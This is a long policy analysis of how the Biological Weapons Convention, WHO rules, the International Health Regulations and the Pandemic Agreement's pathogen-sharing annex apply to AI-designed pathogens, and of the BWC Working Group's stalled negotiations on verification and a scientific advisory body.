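The wording of Article X supports this narrow reading. In that article, the parties promised to exchange "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", but the negotiators did not mention such information in Articles I, III or IV. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that they left it out on purpose, or at least that they were thinking of physical things. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* similarly argues that governments drafted such agreements to control state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, while the relevant capabilities, including AI-enabled design, are now much more widely distributed.

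### Why Articles III and IV may reach it anyway

The case for a wider reading rests on the activities that the treaty bans. States may not "develop" prohibited agents, and development starts well before anyone grows anything. A weapons programme that trains a model to design a pathogen is developing that pathogen in any ordinary sense of the word, so the state would breach Article I even though the model itself is not a banned item. Whether an early project breaches the article might still be arguable, because the text does not mention research or define where research ends and development begins.

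The parties also agreed in 2011 that Article I applies to scientific developments "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". Computer science is now one of those fields, although the parties were probably not considering chatbots at the time.

Article III forbids states to assist others "in any way" to acquire biological weapons, and assistance need not be a physical object. A government that sent a tailored dataset to another country's weapons laboratory would surely be assisting it. In 2011, the parties agreed that nobody should use Article III to restrict transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials" for peaceful purposes. They would have had little need to say so if the article could never apply to knowledge.

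Article III bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but it bans assistance only to states, groups of states and international organisations. UNODA's summary obscures this difference by using the word "anyone". Taken literally, the article might not forbid a government from advising a terrorist cell if it handed over no material. At the Seventh BWC Review Conference, the parties agreed that the article covers recipients at the "international, national or sub-national levels". This helps, but the article uses "recipient" only for transfers, so it remains unclear whether the ban covers advice to non-state groups.

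Article IV is the best support for the wider reading. It requires each party to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control. Prevention means more than punishing people afterwards. If an AI model would enable a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen, keeping it away from beginners is arguably a necessary measure, whether or not the model counts as a weapon.

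On this argument, a government's legal duty depends partly on how much AI helps, which the trials so far have not settled. A government that saw no need for restrictions in 2025 could reasonably defend that position. Its position would be harder to defend if a trial of newer models showed a large effect and it still did nothing.

The BWC does not seem to make models or data illegal in themselves. It forbids states to use them in weapons programmes or supply them to another state's programme, and it probably requires governments to restrict a model once they have good evidence that it would help someone make a weapon. De Vries writes in the Lieber Institute commentary that the treaty's scope is "broad enough to cover these developments". This is right about the weapons that AI might help people make, but less certain for the AI tools themselves.

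The parties could settle much of this themselves. International law requires interpreters to take account of later agreements among a treaty's parties about its meaning, which is why the review conference texts carry weight. But the parties last agreed on an article-by-article declaration in 2016, before today's AI models existed. At the next conference, in 2027, they could confirm by consensus that Articles III and IV apply to models and data. An amendment would take effect once a majority of parties accepted it, but it would bind only the states that accepted it.

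The subject has at least been raised with diplomats. In November 2025 the treaty's support unit and UNIDIR held an online briefing on AI design tools, titled *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (UNIDIR, 2025). Khotcholava (2026) argued that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*.

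### What the treaty leaves to national law

Only states are parties to the BWC, so a private company can't breach it; companies are bound by national law instead. If a company releases a dangerous model, the question under the treaty is whether its government did enough to prevent the consequences.

The parties have agreed on some of what those laws should contain. In 2011 they called for criminal penalties, secure laboratories and effective export controls, and asked governments to apply their laws to citizens abroad if their constitutions allow it. They also encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. They set no minimum penalty and did not mention AI developers.

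The American statute that implements the Convention makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. A developer who knowingly helped a foreign biological weapons programme could go to prison for life, but one who published a model for general use, aware that someone might misuse it, would almost certainly not have committed this crime.

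Export controls were written for goods, so they don't fit downloads well. An exporter of fermentation equipment can ask who the buyer is, and an official can refuse a licence, but a developer who posts model weights on a public website has no particular buyer to check. UNDEF's *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado*, an article on the website of Argentina's defence university, includes software code, algorithms and genetic sequences among the "intangible technologies" that are already hard to control. The Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, a series of policy briefs, adds that open-source models are largely not bound by any enforceable commitment against harmful use.

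Some governments have started to regulate AI developers directly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes EU rules that require providers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report incidents. Openly released models are exempt from some of the EU's rules, but not from these duties if they are in the highest-risk class. The duties may not apply to a specialised biological design tool that does not qualify as general-purpose. Recent American policy has concentrated on companies that synthesise DNA, asking them to screen orders and verify customers. There is still no standard threshold at which a model's biological abilities should trigger restrictions. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (2024), Patrick and Barton list guardrails against AI-assisted bioweapons among the measures governments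 have yet to create.

Codes of conduct could spread faster than laws. One expert in a UNIDIR (2026) series recommended that BWC members extend their codes to cover AI professionals and the training and release of biological models. The expert praised the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists, but found them "heavily oriented towards wet-lab scientists". An engineer with no training in biology would at least learn from a code that the subject has rules, but a company could ignore the code without penalty.

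Developers who test their own models for biological risk also depend on national law. The *International AI Safety Report* raised the concern that such testing might breach the BWC. Asking a model questions, or having volunteers practise on harmless organisms, creates no prohibited agent. But a developer who made a real pathogen to see whether the model's advice works would have to show that the work had a protective purpose and that this purpose justified the quantity, and would need whatever permits the country requires.

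Projects that cross borders divide the responsibility further. The Lieber Institute commentary identifies cloud laboratories, where robots run experiments that customers order online, as a source of disputes over jurisdiction. A user in one country might take a design from a model developed in a second and order the experiments from a laboratory in a third. Under Article IV, each of the three governments must prevent weapons development within its own jurisdiction. The treaty does not specify which of them should act first or require the developer to tell any of them what the user asked.

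## Why does the Convention still have no inspectors or scientific body?

The BWC has no inspectors and no scientific body to advise its members on new technology. Members have tried and failed to create inspections since the early 1990s, largely because the consensus rule lets any one of them block a decision. A Working Group is now close to agreeing on a scientific body, but it can offer at most another round of talks on inspections.

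Negotiators left verification out of the treaty in 1972, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory and partly because Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

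### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 a review conference asked government experts to find out whether verification was scientifically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications and studying satellite images. Others needed people on site to interview staff, audit records and take samples.

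The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned activities from permitted ones, but that some combinations could be useful. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant may use the same kind of fermenter, so an inspector learns little from the fermenter alone but may find discrepancies by comparing it with the plant's declaration, purchase records and a few samples.

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to turn such measures into a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, including some biodefence laboratories. A new international organisation would have visited some of those sites and investigated alleged violations.

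The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would do little to uncover or deter cheating, and that visits could expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and biotechnology companies. He added that no redrafting would fix these problems.

The first objection was partly right, because a state could run a small weapons project in an undeclared building and routine visits to declared sites would miss it. But the protocol also provided for investigations when one state suspected another, and a government that has to keep false records for years is more likely to be caught than one that keeps none. The second objection was about which states would bear the burden of inspections. The United States had more secrets to protect than most states because it had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence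 programme.

The other members could have continued without the United States, but few saw much point in a protocol that the country with the most biotechnology would not join. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and that month's review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate has never formally ended. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still includes a promise not to "supersede, supplant or change it", which reassures governments that would like to resume the old negotiations.

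From 2003 the members met every year to discuss set topics, such as disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. They could exchange views but not negotiate. In 2016 the review conference could not agree on a programme of meetings and left the decision to the 2017 annual meeting.

The United States had softened its position by 2021, when Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins proposed a new working group, according to CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings. The 2022 review conference created one. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said its main achievement had been "to break a 21-year-old deadlock".

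### What the Working Group may do

The conference gave the Working Group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. It assigned seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
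- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisation, institutions and finance.

The Working Group can recommend legally binding measures but cannot adopt them. It must agree on its report by consensus and send it to the next review conference, which also decides by consensus. A government that opposes a recommendation therefore has at least two chances to block it.

The 2022 conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms "with a view to establishing" them. One would review science and technology, and the other would support international cooperation. Delegates have since spent much of their time on how the two would work.

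### A scientific body that could study AI

The proposed science mechanism has two standing bodies because governments wanted every state party to be able to take part, but also wanted a group small enough to write a useful report. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, each state party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and produce a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then meet twice, for three days each time, and write a report with findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study a narrow question in depth with help from outside specialists, but neither they nor the standing bodies could make policy.

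The draft does not mention AI in its recommendations or in the terms of reference for either mechanism. It refers to "emerging and converging technologies" and would have the scientists advise on any development that could pose a significant risk of weapons use. This wording easily covers an AI model that helps people design pathogens. The more serious obstacle is that a review conference would choose the broad themes by consensus. Because the report does not name AI, a government that did not want the scientists to examine it could try to keep it off the list.

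The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, wants the subject covered. He opened the August 2026 session by citing the new viruses researchers had designed with AI. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he warned that a gap might open between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them, and told delegates that closing it was "precisely why our work here matters".

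The mechanism would be slow relative to AI development. Suppose the annual meeting of states parties asks in December whether the latest models help beginners make a pathogen. Under the October 2025 timetable, the Review Group would meet by March, the Reporting Committee would hold its two meetings later in the year, and governments would receive an answer the following December. By then developers would have replaced most of those models. A temporary group might be quicker, but it would need money, and under the draft a single government could block it by objecting in writing before a deadline.

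The wording of the question would matter too. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) points out that experts may know things that the people asking do not, and that advice fails when the procedure gives them no chance to explain. If governments asked only about chatbots, for example, the scientists might have to leave out biological design tools. Many of the delegates arguing over the rules had never worked with a scientific advisory body. Some had attended briefings on the subject before the 2022 conference, but diplomats change posts every few years, and by February 2026 only a handful of those people were still present.

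This mechanism would have two advantages over the General Assembly's AI Panel. It could recommend action, and it could examine military work, because the draft allows the Reporting Committee to include people from "defence and military organisations". The draft also invites candidates from universities, research institutions and biological companies. It does not list AI companies, although they hold much of the evidence. They would probably take part through a temporary group, which could invite their staff.

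Governments would have more influence over the BWC's scientists than over the AI Panel, because each state party would nominate its own experts. These experts would promise to act independently and declare conflicts of interest, but in August delegates could not agree on what should happen if someone made a false declaration. They also disagreed about whether every scientific report should require consensus, although many who wanted consensus would accept a text that recorded each side's view. The October draft requires consensus but lets experts include minority opinions, which should stop one person from suppressing a finding.

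The proposed scientific body might not last. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out draft wording in August that would have the review conference decide whether to renew the body's mandate. If that decision also needed consensus, any member could close the body by refusing to renew it. In February, some delegates preferred that the body continue until a review conference ended it.

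### The cooperation mechanism

Many developing countries will accept a scientific body only if they also get the help with peaceful biology that Article X promises. The cooperation mechanism is meant to provide that help. In the October 2025 draft, a Steering Group of 20 states parties would select projects such as laboratory training, equipment and disease surveillance. The full membership would then approve or reject the programme as a whole.

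A voluntary fund would pay for the projects. Recipients would be encouraged to contribute 10 per cent of the cost, or 5 per cent if they were among the least developed countries or small island states, and could give part of that in goods or services.

Better laboratories would help countries notice deliberate outbreaks as well as natural ones, so the programme has some security value. Its main value in the negotiations, however, is political. Some governments insist that neither of the two mechanisms should look more important than the other, so in August delegates reordered paragraphs mostly to make the decisions on them mirror each other.

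### Two years of drafts

The first big disappointment came in December 2024, when the Working Group's fifth session ended without agreement on the mechanisms. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) place this about halfway through the process. An agreement then would have left time for a special conference to set up the mechanisms well before 2027. Instead, the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) scheduled two more sessions for 2025.

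In August 2025 delegates worked from a single "rolling text" that covered all seven topics, and on 1 October the chair issued it as a draft final report. Delegates did not adopt the report at the December session. As Guthrie noted, an agreement would have created considerable pressure to act on it immediately, and without one that pressure disappeared.

By then the chair had begun to colour-code the text. Green marked passages that delegates had accepted in formal meetings, and yellow marked those they had accepted informally. The rest was still in dispute. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the coloured share rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent during an extra week of talks in February. It had reached 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

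The report may be further from completion than that figure makes it look, because the figure measures the amount of text. Meyer warned in February that what remained "may be the most difficult parts". Green passages are provisional, because states can withdraw their agreement to them if the whole report fails. Agreement on yellow passages is weaker still. On the first day in August, delegates refused to confirm several passages they had already accepted in private, and Meyer sent everyone home early to consider whether they wanted "to be serious".

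Small problems used up time as well. Delegates found that an old English text called for reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years, and had to check it against the other five official languages. The chair then split the work among small groups that met at the same time. This was more productive, but some delegations had only one person available and could not follow all the groups.

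CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But the United States was the only country to oppose a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientists, and the only one to speak in plenary against letting the cooperation fund take money from donors outside the treaty. At one point, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider the same paragraph.

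### The remaining disputes

| Dispute | What divides governments | Position after the August 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral coercive measures (mainly sanctions and trade restrictions) | Importing countries want to challenge refused exports; exporting countries want the final say | Main paragraph agreed, one sub-paragraph open |
| Verification | Whether measures must be legally binding, and which articles they should cover | Almost all sub-paragraphs agreed |
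| Funding of cooperation | Whether donors outside the treaty may contribute, and how much influence donors should have | Open |
| Consensus and annual meetings | Whether the new bodies need consensus, and what annual meetings may decide | Largely postponed by the chair |

Sanctions may be the hardest of these issues to settle, because governments have held the same positions for decades. Governments that may later want to restrict exports of biological AI models have another reason to oppose a right to contest export refusals.

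The dispute over funding is newer. The European Union is not a state party, so a fund closed to outside donors could not accept its money. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. American delegates did not make clear why they objected, and CBW Events thought their position appeared to reflect a change in national policy.

In February, the United States proposed limiting future talks on verification to Article I and to Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted the talks to cover "all provisions of the Convention", including Article X. Verification would then also check whether rich countries share their technology. In August the Dutch diplomat who led the small group found a compromise for some of the text by borrowing language from Article I.

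Even if members agreed to the whole draft, the Convention would not have inspectors soon. The draft would create another working group to study inspections, mandatory declarations, investigations and a possible new organisation to run them. The group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Governments would then have to negotiate and ratify any binding measures.

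### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role, but did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it, or what would happen if it found something suspicious. An American president's wish to enforce the treaty was still notable, because the United States had ended the last serious negotiations on verification.

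Little of this has reached the negotiations. CBW Events' daily accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions record American positions on donors, gender balance and the scope of verification, but no proposal for an AI system. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". A voluntary AI tool would be compatible with that position, but it is hard to see how it would enforce anything.

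AI could make some of the remote measures that VEREX studied much cheaper. Governments are supposed to submit yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories and biodefence programmes. A model could read these in every official language and compare them with scientific papers, job advertisements, equipment purchases and satellite images. Few foreign ministries have the staff to do that. Software can also search a pathogen's genome for signs of engineering, which might help investigators after an outbreak.

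Many states submit no declaration, and a state with a secret programme would try to leave few traces of it in public data. Published text also cannot prove what a laboratory intends to do with a dangerous virus.

False alarms would be a problem even for a very good AI system. Suppose there are 10,000 laboratories worth watching and five of them belong to weapons programmes. If the system detects 95 per cent of the weapons laboratories and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others, it will flag about 205 laboratories, of which only about five belong to weapons programmes. Someone would have to visit the flagged laboratories to tell them apart, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do so. A working AI system would therefore increase the need for inspectors.

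Trust might be the biggest difficulty. Russia and Iran would probably not accept an accusation based on a system that an American company had trained on data they could not see. If the developers published the system so everyone could check it, a government with something to hide could use it to test its cover story.

The administration could start small without waiting for consensus. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft encourages governments to hold voluntary trials of verification measures with industry and to share the results. The United States could run its system on its own declared laboratories, send inspectors to those the system flags, and publish how often the system was wrong. The proposed verification group would have a mandate to consider new technology, so American diplomats could present the results there if the group is created.

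### The last session

The tenth and last scheduled session of the Working Group opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message from Secretary-General Guterres. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes him as saying that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". He urged delegates to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

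Guterres also said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The report could supply the first two if the 2027 conference approved them, but it could only start new talks on verification. A Secretary-General has no vote in the Working Group, and the delegations holding out in August had already heard similar warnings.

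The session was due to end on 11 December. As of 7 December its outcome was undecided.

If delegates adopt the report, it will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 with draft decisions to establish both mechanisms. The annual meeting of states parties, due on 14 to 16 December, is to set the conference's dates. Meyer has suggested writing parts of the report so that the conference can put them into effect at once, because anything the conference only starts might have to wait until 2032.

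The science mechanism would need some preparation before then. Under an approach that gained support in February, its chair would draw up a list of committee members for the conference to approve. But a new mechanism would have no chair, so states would need a special arrangement for the first appointments. The first scientific advice would probably not arrive before 2028.

If delegates fail to agree, the Working Group's mandate will expire with no report to send. The 2027 conference could still take up the draft and agree on the same words, but Bencini doubts that it would. On his last working day in Geneva, in August, he said he was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", and that governments would not repeat the work. CBW Events similarly expects that many governments would refuse to pay for another four years of meetings.

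A few delegates have begun to talk privately about moving some of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could create a scientific body without also setting up a cooperation fund. However, the Protocol covers only the use of weapons, so scientists working under it could help investigate an attack but would have a weak claim to examine a laboratory still using AI to design a weapon.

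## What can the health, animal, food and environment bodies do about engineered pathogens?

If an engineered pathogen makes people ill, governments must report the outbreak to WHO whatever its origin. Similar duties apply to diseases of animals and plants. Before anyone falls ill, the bodies responsible for health, farming and the environment can do much less. They advise laboratories on security and decide which experiments on two eradicated viruses may go ahead. None of them may search a laboratory for weapons, determine who made a pathogen or order a company to withdraw an AI model.

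### WHO's three ways of making rules

WHO has the widest legal powers of these bodies. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) lets member states make rules in three ways at the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting.

| Article | Type of rule | Whom it binds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Treaty on any matter within WHO's competence, adopted by two thirds | States that accept it | Tobacco convention (2003), Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
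| 21 | Regulations on five listed subjects | Every member that does not reject them in time | International Health Regulations (IHR) |
| 23 | Recommendation on any matter within WHO's competence | Nobody | Influenza framework (2011), resolution on laboratory risks (2024) |

After a treaty is adopted under Article 19, each member must take some action towards accepting it within eighteen months. A member that does not accept the treaty must give WHO its reasons.

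Recommendations can also lead to binding commitments. The influenza framework does not bind governments, but WHO uses it to sign binding contracts with vaccine makers, which promise part of their pandemic production in return for virus samples.

Article 21 may be the most promising for engineered pathogens, because regulations adopted under it bind every government that doesn't opt out. Its five subjects include procedures "designed to prevent the international spread of disease" and the safety of biological products in international trade. A lawyer could argue that one or both cover DNA sold by post, and that WHO could therefore require governments to have DNA orders screened. An AI model would be much harder to fit under any of the five. WHO has never used the article for either purpose, and if it did, the countries with the largest biotechnology industries could opt out.

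### An outbreak of any origin

The International Health Regulations (IHR) have 196 states parties, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They define a disease as a harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", so a government cannot withhold a report because it suspects that the disease came from a laboratory or an attack.

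That phrase was a compromise. When governments rewrote the IHR in 2005, some wanted an explicit article on suspected deliberate releases, and others feared it would turn a health agency into a weapons inspector. The final text covers deliberate releases without naming them. The United States then filed a statement saying it understood the rules to cover natural, accidental and deliberate releases, and Iran objected.

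The IHR can apply before anyone is ill, because a reportable "event" includes an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. If thieves took vials of an engineered virus from a laboratory, the government might well have to tell WHO. If they instead copied the virus's genome from a computer, it is doubtful that the government would have to report it. A scientist asking a chatbot how to make the virus would probably not be a reportable event.

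Berman (2026) argues in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that the IHR, the Pandemic Agreement and the BWC already oblige states to prevent the misuse of biological agents, however people make them. On this view, governments must act on the risks of synthetic DNA even though the treaties do not mention it, and could confirm this in a statement at a WHO meeting. The argument is stronger for the BWC, in which states promised to prevent weapons development, than for the IHR, which mostly require them to detect outbreaks and respond. A country could have excellent disease surveillance but no law on who may buy DNA. Berman leaves aside the regulation of AI models as a separate problem.

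Governments have since amended the IHR. They submitted more than 300 proposals after the COVID-19 pandemic, adopted a much smaller set by consensus in June 2024, and brought them into force on 19 September 2025. The main changes were these:

- Each state must designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the rules, a change that the University of Ottawa's *Global health law evolves* ranks first among the amendments.
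- WHO's Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is overwhelming health systems, or is likely to, and disrupting societies.
- A new committee of states parties oversees implementation, and a financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for it.

The amendments apply in most member states but give WHO no new powers, as the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, points out. The Director-General's emergency recommendations remain advisory, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. None of the amendments concerns deliberate release or AI.

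### A treaty that nobody can sign

The Pandemic Agreement was meant to cover what the IHR leave out, especially prevention and vaccine sharing. It is only the second treaty negotiated under Article 19, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). A committee of the Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 states abstaining, including Iran and Russia, and the full Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025.

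The pandemic treaty still binds no one. In the adopting resolution, published by WHO (2025), governments agreed to open it for signature only after the Assembly had adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). It would then need sixty ratifications to enter into force. NPR's headline, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), is therefore wrong that the treaty has been signed, but the health governance scholar Suerie Moon's description of "continued limbo" is fair.

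The annex would set the terms on which countries that find a dangerous pathogen quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and companies that use them share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, Article 12 requires participating manufacturers to offer WHO a target of 20 per cent of their production as they make it, at least half of that as a donation ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). A company making ten million doses a week would aim to set aside two million for WHO, donating at least one million and selling the rest at affordable prices.

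Negotiators had a year to work out the details and missed the deadline. On 1 May 2026 they agreed to ask for more time (WHO, 2026). Later that month all member states supported an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a deal. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), which lists further rounds for January, February and March. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

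The dispute is mainly about what each side must do first. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries insist on access and benefits "on an equal footing". Many developed countries want a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus their scientists find in a remote animal population may not yet threaten anyone. A delegate quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) said developing countries would not accept a duty to share while rich ones refused to provide benefits early in an outbreak. The article comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sympathises with that position, but it reproduces the draft text.

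The annex would probably cover an engineered virus. The September draft covers any pathogen with "the potential for sustained transmission in humans" that could cause a pandemic emergency, whatever its origin. Governments accept that they will need both a list of known pathogens and a way to assess new ones, but they have not settled the wording for unknown and novel pathogens, which would include an AI-designed virus. A design that existed only as a computer file would probably fall outside the annex, because no country would have detected a pathogen.

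### What the Agreement requires on laboratory security

The Pandemic Agreement's provisions on security are brief. Its preamble recalls the BWC "as relevant". Article 4 would require each party to cover laboratory risks in its pandemic prevention plans, including through biosafety and biosecurity training, but only in accordance with national law and "subject to the availability of resources". Under Article 9, the parties would promote faster research that complied with existing biosafety and biosecurity rules.

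A government with no such rules could therefore comply fairly easily. The parties' conference may adopt guidelines on prevention, but they would not be binding. WHO could not make up for weak national laws either. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports that governments stated that nothing in the Agreement lets WHO "direct, order, alter, or prescribe national laws or policies". They wrote this partly to answer a popular fear that WHO would impose lockdowns, but it would also prevent the agency from ordering a country to license dangerous experiments.

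### Who may download a dangerous genome

The annex may matter more for AI than the treaty itself, because it will set rules for genetic sequence data, which developers use to train biological design tools. Scientists can also build some viruses from such data without a natural sample. Berman notes that they have done so with polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox.

Article 12 requires the system to address both "traceability measures and open access to data", which can conflict. Traceability means recording who received a sample or sequence and what they did with it, which is difficult if anyone can download the sequence anonymously. The article also requires the system to follow existing laws on biosecurity, export control and data protection.

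In a February 2026 letter, IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), scientists and campaigning organisations told governments that such references were inadequate. They objected that the draft did not require recipients to identify themselves or accept enforceable conditions. They wanted databases to log access, users to report laboratory accidents, and scientists to tell WHO about research that made a pathogen more dangerous. No UN body now routinely receives information about such research.

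The letter's evidence on AI is weaker than its recommendations. It relies partly on a 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots, which is much less informative than the later trials with control groups. Many of the signatories also campaign for benefit-sharing, and a register of users would help show which companies owe something. This doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it helps explain why negotiators who care mostly about vaccines and specialists who care mostly about weapons can both want users to register.

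Registration is compatible with speed in an emergency, despite the usual objection that it slows science. Speed mattered in January 2020, when vaccine makers started work within days of Chinese scientists releasing the genome of the new coronavirus. But much of the world's coronavirus data then went through GISAID, a database whose users must identify themselves. The stronger objection is that registration would achieve little for older data, because the genomes of many dangerous viruses have been in anonymous public archives for years, and nobody can recall the copies.

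AI also makes tracing samples and sequences harder. Negotiators broadly agree that each one should carry a permanent identifier, according to Ramakrishnan. An identifier could show that a company downloaded a sequence, but once the company has trained a model on millions of sequences, the model's output carries no identifiers. The annex would have to regulate training or restrict the most sensitive data before training begins. Some researchers have proposed restricting pathogen data according to five levels, ranked by how much the data in each could help a model acquire dangerous capabilities.

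African countries have proposed a "federated model" that would give governments more control. As Cullinan describes it, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would need an access agreement with the holder and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Holders could also refuse access to suspicious users. However, security would depend on many separate databases, some run by institutions with little money to protect them. African governments proposed the model to secure benefits, and they would need to add common security standards for it to prevent misuse as well.

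### Guidance without enforcement

WHO's most detailed work on dual-use research is advisory. Its Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences, published in September 2022, covers accidents, deliberate misuse and research that could do harm despite good intentions. It gives governments, universities, funders and journals tools for deciding whether a project needs safeguards. WHO now has a technical advisory group on dual-use research, but the group cannot approve or stop an experiment.

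WHO's framework came out two months before ChatGPT, so it is of limited use on chatbots. In the passage that IT for Change cites, WHO warned that biological data for research have "dual use potential" and that institutions need ways to keep them secure. This is still good advice for anyone assembling data to train a biological model.

WHO mentioned AI more directly in its laboratory biosecurity guidance of June 2024. It advised laboratories to reduce the risks from new technologies, including AI and the genetic modification of pathogens, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. It also advised them to use standard agreements when they transfer their most dangerous materials, with a policy on publishing the resulting data. The guidance is addressed to laboratories and the authorities that supervise them, so a software company that trains a design tool but never handles microbes could reasonably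 conclude that it doesn't apply to them. WHO's separate guidance on AI in health care deals mainly with patients, privacy and bias.

Advice can still influence what happens in countries that have no biosecurity framework. Berman finds that most countries lack one, and a ministry drafting its first law may copy WHO's text. But if a university ignores WHO's framework and decides to test AI-proposed changes to an influenza virus, WHO has no right to see the proposal and can only express concern if it hears of the experiment.

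### Smallpox, an exception

WHO reviews experiments on live smallpox virus. After the disease was eradicated, governments reduced the known stocks to two sites, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in Russia. In 1996 the Health Assembly recommended destroying these stocks on 30 June 1999, but in 1999 it postponed this so that research could continue, and both sites still hold the virus.

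Scientists at either site who want to work with the live virus must submit a proposal to WHO. An international advisory committee considers whether the work is necessary for public health, for example to test a drug that could not be tested properly any other way. WHO also inspects the sites' safety and security, usually every two years, and reports to the Assembly. WHO's rules bar all other laboratories from holding more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and are one of the few international limits on synthetic DNA.

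The arrangement depends on Assembly resolutions, which are recommendations, and on the consent of the American and Russian governments, with no treaty to bind them. Both governments have had good reasons to cooperate, since each wants to know what the other is doing and neither wants a third country to acquire the virus.

This system would be difficult to extend to engineered pathogens in general. WHO has to watch one named virus at two known sites, whereas thousands of laboratories could make a modified virus, and a new one has no name to put on a list. When a Canadian team built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, the smallpox rules gave WHO no power to approve or forbid the work, although the experiment suggested how someone might recreate smallpox. In 2014, American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom in Maryland, so even the count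 of two sites had been wrong.

### Animals, crops and food

The other eradicated virus under international control is rinderpest, a cattle disease that caused famines in Africa and was declared extinct in 2011. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN specialised agency, and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an older body in Paris that is outside the UN system, approve the laboratories that may keep the virus and review proposed research on it. They also encourage laboratories to sequence their samples and then destroy them. Destroying the samples removes the risk of a leak or theft, but a future laboratory might use the sequence data to rebuild the virus.

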